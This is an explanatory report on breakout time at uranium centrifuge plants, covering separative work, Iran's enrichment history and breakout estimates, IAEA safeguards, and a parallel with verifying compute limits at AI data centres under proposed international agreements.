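# Breakout time in centrifuge enrichment plants and its parallel in AI data centres

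## What do enrichment plants do, and what is breakout time?

A uranium enrichment plant raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in a supply of uranium. Most power reactors run on uranium with 3 to 5% uranium-235, while nuclear weapons typically use uranium with about 90%. The same equipment can make either. The difference is in how the operator runs it, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?*, an explainer by a former official of the US National Nuclear Security Administration. A government that builds a plant to fuel its reactors therefore also acquires a means of making bomb material. Breakout time, the usual measure of how close this brings a state to a bomb, is the time the state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon, counted from the decision to start.

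Proliferation is harder to prevent because the gas centrifuge, the machine used in modern enrichment plants, is also the most economical way to enrich uranium for power reactors. For that reason, Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) call it "essentially impossible to abandon" in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. The technology has spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and from there to Libya, Iran and North Korea. A state that has reactors, or only plans to build them, can argue that it needs its own plant so that no foreign supplier can cut off its fuel. The usual objection, often correct, is that buying enrichment abroad costs less. But Wood and colleagues estimate that even at three times the market price, domestic enrichment would add less than 10% to the cost of nuclear power, a small premium for a secure supply.

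### Uranium, centrifuges and cascades

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which has three more neutrons per atom and cannot sustain the chain reaction that a bomb needs. The two isotopes behave alike chemically, so a plant has to separate them by weight, which differs by little more than 1%.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, divides enriched uranium into two classes in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). Low-enriched uranium (LEU) contains less than 20% uranium-235, and highly enriched uranium (HEU) contains 20% or more. HEU counts as "direct use" material, meaning that someone could make an explosive device from it without enriching it further. Weapons programmes normally want about 90%, which analysts call weapons-grade, so uranium at 60% is highly enriched but not weapons-grade. Some research reactors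 use fuel enriched to around 20%, which gives a state a civilian reason to enrich up to the HEU threshold.

A gas centrifuge is a hollow tube that spins uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed. The heavier uranium-238 tends to move towards the wall, and the machine produces one stream with slightly more uranium-235 than before and another with slightly less. One centrifuge enriches uranium very little, so operators connect hundreds or thousands in a cascade, in which each stage enriches the uranium a little further. In *How Close Is Iran to the Bomb?*, Samore (2022) notes that engineers connect a cascade for highly enriched uranium (HEU) differently from one for low-enriched uranium (LEU), although the individual centrifuges are the same.

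### Measuring the effort, the material and the time

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU) rather than by the weight of the product, because a kilogram of uranium at 90% uranium-235 takes far more enriching than a kilogram at 4%. Separative work is a measure of effort, not energy, and depends on how much uranium goes in and comes out and on the proportion of uranium-235 in each stream. Dividing the SWU needed to make a given amount of enriched uranium by the SWU a plant can deliver in a year gives a rough estimate of how many years the job would take. For example, a hypothetical plant with a capacity of 400 SWU a year would take about three months to complete a job of 100 SWU.

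An estimate of breakout time also depends on how much uranium a weapon is assumed to need. Most estimates use the IAEA's "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which the agency cannot rule out that a nuclear explosive device could be made. For HEU it is 25 kg of contained uranium-235. The agency uses the figure to plan its inspections. It allows for material lost in processing and manufacture, and the IAEA warns against confusing it with a critical mass, the smallest amount that will sustain a chain reaction.

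Writers use the 25 kg figure to mean different things. *Uranium*, a chapter in a guide to the 2015 Iran deal from Harvard's Belfer Center, follows the agency and counts 25 kg of uranium-235, which comes to about 28 kg of metal at 90% enrichment. Samore counts 25 kg of the 90% metal, which contains only 22.5 kg of uranium-235. A difference of about a tenth will rarely change a policy, but it means that two estimates can differ even when they assume the same centrifuges. The Belfer chapter also calls the quantity "somewhat arbitrary", since a state could in theory build a device with less.

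Once the target is fixed, the estimate depends mainly on the plant's total separative capacity and the uranium the state already has to feed into it. Defense One's explainer pictures these as sliders. More or better centrifuges shorten the time, as does a larger or more highly enriched stockpile, and negotiators can let one slider go up if they push another down. This made the measure useful in diplomacy. The negotiators of the 2015 deal wanted to keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more, and a State Department official later said the concept was a useful metric for their goals and helped in "selling it politically", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

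A breakout estimate is still a forecast of something the state has usually never done. Samore compares it to predicting an athlete's time in a race the athlete has never run. Estimators normally assume that the state uses all its known machines and material and that little goes wrong. A government considering the attempt could not be so sure, because it might meet technical problems that outside estimates don't include. Estimators also differ on when to start the clock. Samore starts it when production of weapons-grade uranium begins, which leaves out any days spent preparing the plant. This report includes those days because it counts from the decision to start.

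### What the clock leaves out

Breakout time ends when the state has enough enriched uranium for a weapon, but at that point the uranium is still in a gas. The state would then have to convert the gas to metal, make a core from it, and assemble the core with the explosives and other parts of a working device. To threaten anyone at a distance, it would also have to fit the device to a missile or other means of delivery.

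Estimates for this remaining work range from weeks to a year or more, mostly because they are based on different assumptions about preparation. The IAEA allows one to three weeks to turn a pure HEU compound into finished metal components, on the assumption that the necessary facilities already exist, the state has tested its processes, and the non-nuclear parts are ready. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* puts the steps after enrichment at several months or longer. The Congressional Research Service reports that, at the time of the 2015 deal, US intelligence agencies thought Iran would need about a year for everything apart from the uranium. The agencies also assumed that Iran could do this work while it was enriching. If so, the two periods overlap, and adding them would overstate the total.

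Breakout time covers only the production of the material, partly because this is generally the hardest part of building a bomb. The later steps are also easier to hide than enrichment at a known plant, which inspectors monitor, as the Arms Control Association points out. The end of enrichment may be the last moment at which outsiders know where the material is.

### Declared plants and secret ones

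The IAEA began work in 1957 and carries out most of its inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept the agency's safeguards, which are the inspections, measurements and records it uses to check that declared material stays in peaceful use. In return, the treaty affirms their right to civil nuclear energy. Each of these states must report its nuclear material and the places that handle it. A declared facility is a site that its owner has reported, with a stated purpose. Inspectors try to detect the removal of declared material, unreported production at declared facilities, and unreported material or activity anywhere else in the country. They have no power to stop any of it, but the prospect of early detection may deter a government from trying.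 If it tries anyway, early detection gives other governments a chance to act. The warning time is the time between when a violation is detected and when it is complete. If breakout would take two months and inspectors noticed after three weeks, the warning time would be more than five weeks.

In the strict sense, breakout happens at declared facilities. The state uses plants that inspectors already know about and accepts a high risk that they will notice. In a sneak-out, the state makes the material at a secret site instead. This is slower, because it has to build the plant first and cannot use all its declared machines, but the state hopes to avoid detection. US officials long thought Iran was more likely to take this route. The two can overlap, since a sneak-out might use declared and undeclared facilities together, as Olli Heinonen, a former senior IAEA official, observed in a 2015 analysis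 for the Washington Institute. Samore adds a slower course, "creep out", in which a state openly enlarges its declared capacity under inspection and so shortens its breakout time without breaking out.

Iran's two main declared enrichment plants, Natanz and Fordow, both began as secret ones. When outsiders revealed the country's programme in August 2002, Iran was running one secret facility in Tehran and building two more, including the large underground plant at Natanz, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2014). In 2006 it resumed tunnelling into a mountain near Qom, at the site now called Fordow, and it declared that plant only in September 2009, when Western intelligence agencies were about to expose it. Breakout estimates for Iran later rested on these two plants, but both had started as attempts at sneak-out, and an estimate based on declared plants could not have included them while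 they were hidden.

### The parallel with AI data centres

AI data centres present a similar problem because their thousands of specialised chips can do two kinds of work. One is training, in which an AI model learns from data, and this is often the most computationally demanding part of building a model. The other is inference, in which a finished model answers questions or carries out tasks. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes the graphics processing unit, the most common AI chip, as a chip for both training and running models.

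Proposals to limit AI training usually measure it in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, a hundred times that limit, according to the International AI Safety Report as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A data centre's capacity is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. The draft treaty would ban groups of chips worth more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities; 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. FLOP measure the total work in a training run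 and H100-equivalents measure how fast a site can do it, much as SWU and SWU per year do for enrichment.

Writers on AI agreements borrowed the idea of breakout because a data centre declared for inference might be switched to a prohibited training run, and because a limit that looks safe may leave too little time to respond once somebody breaks it. *AI Breakout Time*, a September 2026 essay on the web forum LessWrong, takes the Iran deal as its model. It argues that a permitted AI system could be harmless but still bring a violator so close to a dangerous one that nobody would catch the violator in time. It therefore proposes setting the limit by working backwards from the time needed for detection and response. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies how long each of two rival countries would have to answer a secret advance by the other during a pause in AI development. Gan calls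 any such advance a breakout, which is broader than the nuclear meaning because it includes work at hidden sites as well as declared ones.

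## Why are a few thousand centrifuges enough for a bomb?

A nuclear weapon needs far less enriched uranium than a power reactor does. A large 1,000-megawatt reactor uses about 20 tonnes of uranium enriched to 5% every year, according to *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (Holdren, 2026). The IAEA's significant quantity comes to about 28 kg of weapons-grade uranium. A year of reactor fuel therefore contains about 700 times as much uranium as one weapon.

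The gap in enrichment work is smaller. Holdren gives about 202 SWU for a kilogram at 93% and about 7 SWU for a kilogram at 5%, so a year of reactor fuel takes about 146,000 SWU and 25 kg of weapons uranium takes about 5,000 SWU. A plant just large enough to supply one reactor could do the enrichment for roughly 15 to 30 weapons a year, depending on their type.

Other published figures lead to a similar ratio. *Uranium Enrichment*, a guide from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, puts a year of fuel for a typical large reactor at about 140,000 SWU. *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*, written in autumn 2015 by the Wisconsin Project, a US research group, gives lower figures for both fuel and weapons. It puts a year of fuel for Iran's only power reactor, at Bushehr, at 100,000 SWU and a weapon at 4,000 SWU, so the work needed to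 fuel the reactor for a year would be enough for 25 weapons. Part of the difference is that reactors now use more highly enriched fuel, and that the Wisconsin Project allows only 20 kg of weapons-grade uranium for each weapon.

### Too small for a reactor

The mismatch matters most at plants too small to fuel even one reactor. In October 2015 Iran was operating about 9,000 first-generation centrifuges at Natanz. The Wisconsin Project estimated that these machines would need 10.7 years to make one year of fuel for the Bushehr reactor. To make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, they would need 6.8 months starting from natural uranium, or 1.6 months starting from LEU. The 10.7 years may be too low, since the group calculated it from the weight of LEU that Iran was then producing, and its own figures for separative work imply about 14 years.

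Iran later added many more centrifuges, and better ones. Holdren puts its total capacity just before the Israeli and US strikes of June 2025 at 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year, still short of the about 150,000 that Bushehr would have needed. But even 60,000 SWU would in theory have been enough for roughly six to twelve weapons a year, depending on their type.

The same comparison shaped the reaction in 2009 to Fordow, the plant near Qom, which Iran had designed to hold about 3,000 centrifuges. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), an official said that this was too few to make commercial sense but "the right size" for a bomb or two a year. In *Qom Q&As* (Institute for Science and International Security), US officials estimated slightly less, about one weapon's worth a year, and noted that Iran had designed Natanz for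 54,000 machines to fuel the Bushehr reactor. Intelligence officials quoted in the International Reporting Project's *Iranian site prompts U.S. to rethink assessment* estimated as many as two or three bombs a year, while analysts calculated that Fordow would take at least 20 years to make one year of fuel for a typical large reactor. Estimates would differ by about this much if officials made different assumptions about how well the machines worked and whether they would start from natural uranium or LEU.

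The Federation of American Scientists' *Figuring Out Fordow* disputed the claim that Fordow was the right size for a bomb. It agreed that the plant was far too small for commercial use, but argued that it was also too small to be of much use to a weapons programme. It considered it plausible that Iran had planned several secret plants and outsiders had found only one. The disagreement was largely about the centrifuges' output. Using IAEA reports, the Federation's analysts calculated that Iran was getting only 20 to 25% of the performance one might expect from its machines. They traced the higher figures in common use to hearsay or circular citation. If they were right, a plant with 3,000 of the centrifuges Iran had in 2009 would have been slow to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, although a plant with 3,000 better machines would not.

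A plant's small size does not show what its owner intends. According to the World Nuclear Association, Brazil and Japan together had about 100,000 SWU of capacity in 2022, less than one large reactor needs. Both were adding capacity gradually, and a country that wants to make its own fuel must pass through a stage where it can enrich enough uranium for a bomb but not enough to fuel a reactor.

This made capacity awkward to negotiate over. In July 2014 Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, said that Western governments wanted to hold Iran to 10,000 SWU a year while Iranian officials said the country needed 190,000, according to The Iran Primer's *Latest on Nuke Talks* (2014). The larger number was hard to explain. King's College London's *How big is 190,000 SWU?* (2014) points out that it was nearly twice what experts thought Bushehr required, but much too low for the five to twenty reactors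 that Iranian officials had talked of building. It was small by commercial standards, equal to about 0.3% of the world's capacity in 2022.

The Western figure would have given Iran a tenth of the capacity Bushehr needed, but that was still at least twice the enrichment work needed to make one weapon from natural uranium. A limit on capacity could delay a weapon, but it could not prevent one and still let Iran fuel its reactor.

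### Why most of the work comes early

Counting the uranium-238 atoms a plant has to remove gives a better idea of how far uranium is from weapons grade than the percentage of uranium-235 does. Percentages are misleading because they make the step from 0.7% to 5% look short and the step from 5% to 90% look very long.

*The Uranium Enrichment Process*, a Washington Institute infographic (Katz, 2023), starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, of which 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. Removing 860 of the uranium-238 atoms leaves 133 and brings the uranium to 5% uranium-235. Removing another 105 leaves 28 and brings it to 20%. Removing 23 more brings it to about 60%, and removing another 4 leaves one atom of uranium-238 for seven of uranium-235, or close to 90%.

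Counting atoms somewhat exaggerates how much of the work is done early. By that measure, about 87% of the uranium-238 that has to be removed is gone when the uranium reaches 5% enrichment. *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019), by NTI, a US nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, puts the share of the effort at 70%, with another 20% needed to reach 20% enrichment and the last 10% to reach weapons grade. Each uranium-238 atom takes more effort to remove late in the process than early on, but few are left by then.

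The amount of material also shrinks as enrichment rises. A tonne of natural uranium yields 120 to 130 kg of power-reactor fuel, 26 kg of typical research-reactor fuel, or 5.6 kg of weapons-grade uranium, according to the World Nuclear Association. By the time the uranium is fit for a power reactor, the plant has already removed nearly nine-tenths of the original material. Only the rest needs further processing, so the later increases in enrichment take little work.

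Holdren calculates the work needed to make one kilogram of uranium at 93%. A plant needs 19.7 kg of LEU at 5% as feed. Enriching that LEU from natural uranium takes about 144 SWU, and enriching it to 93% takes another 58, for a total of about 202 SWU. So 71% of the work is done while the uranium is still reactor fuel, and 97% is done by the time it reaches 60%. The share done at the reactor-fuel stage is smaller if the LEU is less enriched. In a 2020 timetable from the Wisconsin Project, which assumes LEU at 3.6%, the share is about two-thirds.

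Most of the enrichment work for a weapon therefore comes before the legal boundary between LEU and HEU. By NTI's figures, a state that enriches uranium to just under 20% has done about 90% of that work without producing any HEU. A large stock of LEU is, in effect, stored enrichment work. This applies mainly to LEU still in gas form, because a state would have to convert finished reactor fuel back to gas before centrifuges could enrich it further.

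### A worked example

Estimators find the enrichment time with one division:

enrichment time = separative work needed ÷ separative work the plant can do per day

After the strikes of June 2025, Iran Watch, a website run by the Wisconsin Project, used this relation to estimate how long Iran might need to make the uranium for five weapons, the number it had planned in its secret weapons programme before 2004. One estimate is for a hypothetical site with 3,132 centrifuges, about the number that Fordow was built to hold. Iran Watch estimates the site's capacity at about 14,338 SWU a year, or 39.28 SWU a day, and compares three starting materials. The last column below shows the work saved compared with starting from natural uranium.

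| Starting material | Amount needed | Work needed | Minimum time | Work saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 22,425 kg | 19,464 SWU | 496 days | none |
| LEU, up to 5% | 2,136 kg | 5,987 SWU | 153 days | 69% |
| HEU, up to 60% | 167 kg | 561 SWU | 15 days | 97% |

For natural uranium, 19,464 SWU divided by 39.28 SWU a day gives 496 days, or about sixteen months. The same machines would take five months with LEU and about two weeks with uranium at 60%. These reductions of 69% and 97% are close to the 71% and 97% that Holdren calculates for a single kilogram, with the small difference due to slightly different enrichment levels in the two calculations.

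These are minimum times that depend on several assumptions. Iran Watch assumes that every centrifuge runs continuously at its expected output. It allows 20 kg of uranium enriched to 90% for each weapon, of which about 16 kg would end up in the finished core. Using the IAEA's significant quantity instead would make the estimated times about 40% longer. Because the IAEA describes Iran's stocks as enriched "up to" a given level, Iran Watch assumes 54% instead of 60% and 4.5% instead of 5%.

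The estimates also leave out the time to build the site and to install and prepare the centrifuges. For a state starting with an empty building, this could easily take longer than the 15 days in the table. Strictly speaking, Iran Watch is describing a sneak-out, because it expects Iran would now use a secret site. The division is the same for a declared plant, where the machines are already in place.

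The two shorter times require Iran to still have the enriched uranium. Iran Watch notes that half of the 60% stock Iran held before the strikes would be enough for five weapons, but nobody outside Iran can check how much is still usable. Iran had still not let inspectors back into any of the bombed facilities in November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

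Breakout time is the time needed to produce enough material for one weapon, so it is shorter than the time needed for five. Lincy and Milhollin (2025) estimated in an earlier version of *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* that 3,000 centrifuges of one of Iran's newer models, starting from natural uranium, would take at least four months to produce enough for one weapon and a year and eight months for five. The work grows in proportion to the number of weapons, so the time does too, provided the starting material does not run out.

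### What shortens or lengthens the time

The size of the stockpile matters as well as its enrichment level, because a state may run out of LEU after the first weapon. The Wisconsin Project estimated that the 6,104 first-generation centrifuges Iran was running in early 2020 could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in a little over two months, but would need at least three and a half years to make enough for five. Iran probably had enough LEU for the first bomb, but it would have had to make the other four from natural uranium, which takes about four times as much work per bomb.

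The number of centrifuges has a simpler effect, since twice as many machines of the same kind do twice as much work in a day. In Iran Watch's example, halving the site to 1,566 machines doubles the times to 992 days from natural uranium, 305 from LEU and 29 from uranium enriched to 60%. Three sites with a third of the centrifuges each would take about as long as the single large one. Because fewer machines take longer, negotiators tried to limit their number. The Wisconsin Project estimated in 2015 that cutting the operating centrifuges from 9,000 to the 5,060 allowed under that year's deal would lengthen a breakout starting with natural uranium from 6.8 months to a year.

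A count of centrifuges can mislead because output per machine varies widely. Iran's first-generation machines have averaged about 0.8 SWU a year. Lincy and Milhollin assume 4 SWU for one newer model and 6.6 SWU for another. They estimate that 3,000 of the more productive model would need at least two and a half months to enrich natural uranium for one weapon, compared with four months for the other model. By Holdren's figures, a typical modern commercial centrifuge in Europe or the United States produces about 50 SWU a year, and about 2,900 of them could supply a large reactor. The Wisconsin Project estimated that supplying the Bushehr reactor would take 126,500 of Iran's first-generation machines.

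A few thousand centrifuges can therefore be a commercial fuel plant, a fast route to a bomb or a fairly slow one. This also helps settle the argument over Fordow. The Federation of American Scientists had good reason in 2009 to doubt what 3,000 poorly performing machines could do, but its objection became much weaker as Iran built better ones. By 2025 Iran also had partly enriched uranium to feed into them, which made a plant of that size even more dangerous.

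In a 2015 analysis for the Washington Institute, Olli Heinonen estimated that 9,000 first-generation centrifuges would need six to seven months to make enough enriched uranium for one weapon, starting from natural uranium. The Wisconsin Project arrived at 6.8 months for the same number of machines. But Heinonen assumed that the work would take about 5,000 SWU and that each machine would do 1 SWU a year, while the Wisconsin Project assumed 4,000 SWU in total and 0.79 SWU per machine a year. Heinonen's higher output per machine offset his higher total, so the similar results do not necessarily mean that both estimates are right.

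The two estimates differed when they started from LEU, with Heinonen's at three months and the Wisconsin Project's at 1.6. Assumptions about the waste may explain part of the difference. A plant never extracts all the uranium-235 from the material it processes, and an operator with plenty of LEU can save work by leaving more uranium-235 in the waste. The Wisconsin Project assumed that Iran would do this, which would use up more of its LEU. A reader who sees only the two estimates could easily mistake this assumption for a disagreement about Iran's programme.

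These times are all minimums because they assume the centrifuges perform perfectly. In another analysis for the Washington Institute, Simon Henderson thinks this is unlikely for Iran, even without the foreign sabotage that has repeatedly damaged its programme. Poor performance adds less time when the starting material is already highly enriched. At half the assumed rate, the example starting from natural uranium would take more than a year longer, while the one starting from 60% would take about two weeks longer.

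## Why can a declared plant change its product so quickly?

Breakout time includes both the enrichment itself and the time a plant that has been making reactor fuel needs to change over to a more highly enriched product. Centrifuge plants change over quickly, much faster than the older plants they replaced.

### Diffusion plants and centrifuge plants

For decades the main way to enrich uranium on a large scale was gaseous diffusion. Compressors pushed uranium hexafluoride gas against a barrier full of tiny holes, and the lighter molecules passed through slightly more readily. One pass separates the isotopes far less than one centrifuge does, so diffusion plants had to repeat the step many more times and were enormous. K-25, which the United States built at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to make uranium for the first atomic bombs, was the largest building in the world in 1944, with almost half a million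 square metres of floor. The last American diffusion plant, at Paducah in Kentucky, ran from 1952 to 2013. At its peak it could draw 3,040 megawatts, about the output of three large power reactors.

A centrifuge plant settles soon after a change in its product because it holds very little gas and needs far fewer steps than a diffusion plant. In a diffusion plant, a large amount of uranium filled the whole line, a little more enriched at each step. To get a more highly enriched product, the operator had to wait for the enrichment to rise along the entire line. Wood and colleagues estimate that a centrifuge plant making LEU for reactors could begin turning it into HEU within days.

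The slow changeover at a diffusion plant would have given inspectors a long time to notice the change before any weapons-grade uranium came out, but at a centrifuge plant they have little more than the time enrichment takes. Wood and colleagues conclude that a state might finish enriching before anyone could organise a political response, which would make safeguards "largely ineffective".

That conclusion depends on the plant's capacity, as they acknowledge. A plant that changes over in days may still need a year to enrich enough uranium for a weapon. The 2015 deal relied on this. Its limits on centrifuges and stored LEU slowed enrichment, although a centrifuge plant could still change over quickly.

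According to Wood and colleagues, few people noticed the weakness in safeguards while the only countries with centrifuges were nuclear-armed states and their close allies. Some American officials had seen a related problem much earlier. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) describes a declassified report, by then more than fifty years old, in which a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission judged that it "would not be too difficult" to build a small secret centrifuge plant. The contractor's concern was sneak-out rather than the conversion of a declared plant, but both risks arise because centrifuge plants are compact and use little electricity, which makes them easier to hide and quicker to convert.

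### Preparation time

Policy analysts recognise two broad ways for a declared plant to move to weapons-grade uranium. The operator can pass already enriched uranium through the existing cascades again (batch recycling) or reconnect the cascades to suit a higher level of enrichment (reconfiguration). *Limiting Iranian Nuclear Activities* (Levi, 2011), a Council on Foreign Relations working paper, considers both when examining how much enrichment capacity Iran could have before it counted as "nuclear capable". *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment* (Glaser, 2008) uses computer simulations to assess how much such scenarios matter for proliferation. The simulations modelled a typical first-generation centrifuge, so the concern is not confined to countries with advanced technology.

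Batch recycling and reconfiguration differ in how long the operator has to prepare and in how much of the preparation inspectors could see. A full estimate therefore has two parts:

breakout time = preparation time + enrichment time

Analysts can calculate the enrichment time from figures that the IAEA publishes, but preparation time is more a matter of judgement. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) attributes some of the disagreement between published estimates to different assumptions about how quickly Iran could reconfigure its centrifuges and install more.

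The preparation period matters most when enrichment is quick. If preparation took two weeks, it would add less than a tenth to the 153 days needed to enrich LEU for five weapons in Iran Watch's example from the previous section. It would almost double the 15 days needed if the state started with uranium at 60%. As Iran's stock became more enriched, it therefore mattered more whether breakout time was counted from the decision or from the first production of weapons-grade uranium.

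Preparation takes much longer if the state first has to install machines. The deal proposed in 2015 let Iran run 5,060 centrifuges and keep about 14,000 more, mainly as spare parts. Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, called it "laughable" to assume that Iran would leave the spares in storage during a breakout. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, a commentary by an American official who had worked on the earlier interim deal, agreed that Iran would use the spares but argued that it could not install them quickly. Iran had installed slightly more than 5,000 centrifuges in the year to November 2012 and 6,000 in the following year. At the faster rate, installing 13,000 more would take over two years.

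A government in a hurry might be faster than this. Iran had installed thousands of machines in some periods of a few months and only hundreds in others, and under the deal it would already have the machines in storage. It would not need to install them all, either, since every extra working cascade would speed up the enrichment. But inspectors could hardly miss thousands of centrifuges moving out of storage, and the Brookings commentary argues that they would raise the alarm as soon as the work began. The storage rule therefore meant that Iran would have to spend time, in view of inspectors, before it could benefit from the spare machines.

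### Iran's changes of enrichment level

Iran has raised its enrichment level several times at plants under inspection. The main plant at Natanz began work in February 2007 with a declared maximum enrichment of less than 5%, and in late 2009 the IAEA measured its product at 3.47%, according to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2010). In a letter the agency received on 8 February 2010, Iran said it would enrich uranium to as much as 20% at the smaller pilot plant at Natanz, to make fuel for a research reactor in Tehran.

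The next day the agency asked Iran not to start until inspectors had put extra safeguards in place. When the inspectors arrived on 10 February, they learned that Iran had started the evening before. Iran's own measurements showed that the plant had reached 19.8% by 11 February. Iran's safeguards agreement requires it to report such a change far enough ahead for the IAEA to adjust its procedures, and the agency concluded that Iran should have given more notice.

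Iran stopped enriching to 20% under the interim deal of November 2013, and it diluted its 20% stock or converted it to other forms. The 2015 deal limited enrichment to 3.67%. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, and in July 2019 Iran went slightly over the limit, to 4.5% (Davenport, 2021, *Iran Enriches Uranium to Higher Levels*). Two much larger increases followed in 2021.

| Production under way | Level | Plant | Notice to the IAEA |
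|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February 2010 | up to 19.8% | Natanz pilot plant | 8 February 2010 |
| 4 January 2021 | 20% | Fordow | 31 December 2020 |
| 17 April 2021 | 55.3%, with a target of 60% | Natanz pilot plant | 13 April 2021 |

The IAEA's *Iran Begins Enriching Uranium to 20 Percent at Fordow* (2021) gives the date of Iran's letter for the January 2021 case. On 4 January the agency confirmed that enrichment to 20% had begun, and an Iranian government spokesman said the first product would come out within hours. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) covers the April 2021 case. Inspectors found on 14 April that Iran had almost finished preparing, and on 17 April that production had begun. By then Iran had switched to a different way of running the plant from the one it had been preparing. Iran reported the figure of 55.3%, and the agency took a sample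 to check it.

In all three cases, production was under way within four days of Iran's notice to the agency. This is good evidence that a working centrifuge plant can change its product quickly, and can do so before inspectors have adapted their procedures. It is weaker evidence about how long a breakout would take. Iran could plan and do some of the work before giving notice. In the January case, for example, a law ordering enrichment to 20% had come into force on 28 December. Two of the three changes were also at a pilot plant, and producing the first uranium at a new level takes far less time than producing enough for a weapon.

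Lincy and Milhollin note that Iran's centrifuges have also not produced uranium at the level usually called weapons-grade, although inspectors found particles not far below that level at Fordow in 2023. Going from 60% to 90% takes little enrichment work, so the lack of a precedent probably reflects Iran's decisions more than any technical barrier.

Iran could not repeat these changes at the same plants today without major repairs. The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all its known enrichment plants except possibly one at Isfahan. Iran had declared that plant to the IAEA on 12 June, and inspectors had planned their first visit for 13 June, the day the bombing began. According to Reuters, the agency still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it contained any nuclear material. Even if a plant has been declared, inspectors cannot notice preparations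 there unless they can see it.

### Why a real plant may be slower

Published estimates usually describe a plant that works as planned, but Iran's plants often had many machines standing idle. According to the IAEA, Iran's main Natanz plant had 8,610 centrifuges installed at the end of January 2010 and was feeding uranium into 3,772 of them, or 44%. Five years later, in the fact sheet for the Washington Institute, Olli Heinonen counted about 9,000 working first-generation machines in Iran and another 9,000 that were not operating. The idle machines were not necessarily broken, and by 2015 the interim deal also prevented Iran from starting up more. But an estimate that counted every installed centrifuge as working would have put Iran's capacity at roughly twice its actual level on both dates.

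Centrifuges are more likely to break when operators hurry. They need careful balancing, and after rushed or careless work they "tend to break in epic fashion", according to the Brookings commentary. Each failure can slow the state down, since staff have to deal with the damage and the plant has fewer machines for the rest of the job. The Arms Control Association lists the number of machines expected to break during a changeover among the assumptions that vary between estimates.

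Inexperience could add further delays. A state breaking out for the first time would be making a new product under pressure, probably while expecting an attack. Iran's staff had less to learn after 2021 than in 2010, because by then they had enriched uranium to both 20% and 60%. Openly raising the enrichment level can therefore shorten a later breakout by giving staff experience, as well as by leaving a more highly enriched stock.

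Some material also does not come out as product when the operator needs it. Between late November 2009 and late January 2010, Iran fed 2,516 kg of uranium hexafluoride into its main Natanz plant. The IAEA found that 259 kg of this, about a tenth, had not come out as either product or waste, mostly because it was still held up in the plant's equipment. The agency considered this consistent with the plant's design. The uranium could still be recovered, but a state with a fixed stock and a short deadline could not use all of its stock at once.

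Outsiders know some centrifuges much better than others. By 2020, the IAEA had reported on Iran's first-generation centrifuges for more than a decade. The United States had also tested its assumptions on a cascade of the same type, according to a *New York Times* report cited by the Arms Control Association. Iran's newer models had no comparable public record. Partly for this reason, estimates of Iran's breakout time based on the same June 2020 IAEA report ranged from three to six months.

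Past output could also understate a plant's capacity if the operator had been holding back. Some critics of the 2015 deal thought that Iran's centrifuges might perform better than the US government assumed. The Brookings commentary considered it unlikely that Iran had hidden much of their capacity, because Iran had wanted for years to build up a large stock of LEU and so had good reason to run them as well as it could. That argument is persuasive for the first-generation machines, which Iran had by then operated for eight years, but it hardly applies to newer models that had not yet enriched uranium on a large scale.

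## How have breakout estimates for Iran changed?

Published estimates of Iran's breakout time fell from at least three years in 2006 to about a month in 2013. The 2015 nuclear deal raised the figure to about a year, but by 2025 it had dropped to a few days. Since Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, nobody outside the country has had enough information to calculate a reliable figure.

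### From three years to one month

An early public estimate appears in *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2006), testimony to the US Senate by David Albright, the head of the Institute for Science and International Security. A month earlier, Iran had announced that a single cascade at its pilot plant had produced LEU. Albright estimated that Iran would need at least three years, until 2009, to make enough HEU for a weapon, and might well need longer. The official US estimate was vaguer. In February 2006 the director of national intelligence, John Negroponte, had said that Iran was likely to be able to produce a weapon "within the next decade", which many people took to mean in five to ten years.

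Most of Albright's three years was construction time. He described two courses Iran might take. It could build a small secret plant, finish it around the end of 2007 at the earliest, and then spend about a year enriching uranium. Or it could install the first 3,000 centrifuges at its main Natanz plant, probably by 2009 or 2010, and then switch them to producing HEU. He noted that the switch could be much quicker once Iran had a good stock of LEU. Later estimators assumed that Iran already had both the plant and the LEU, so much of the fall from three years to one month reflects Iran acquiring them.

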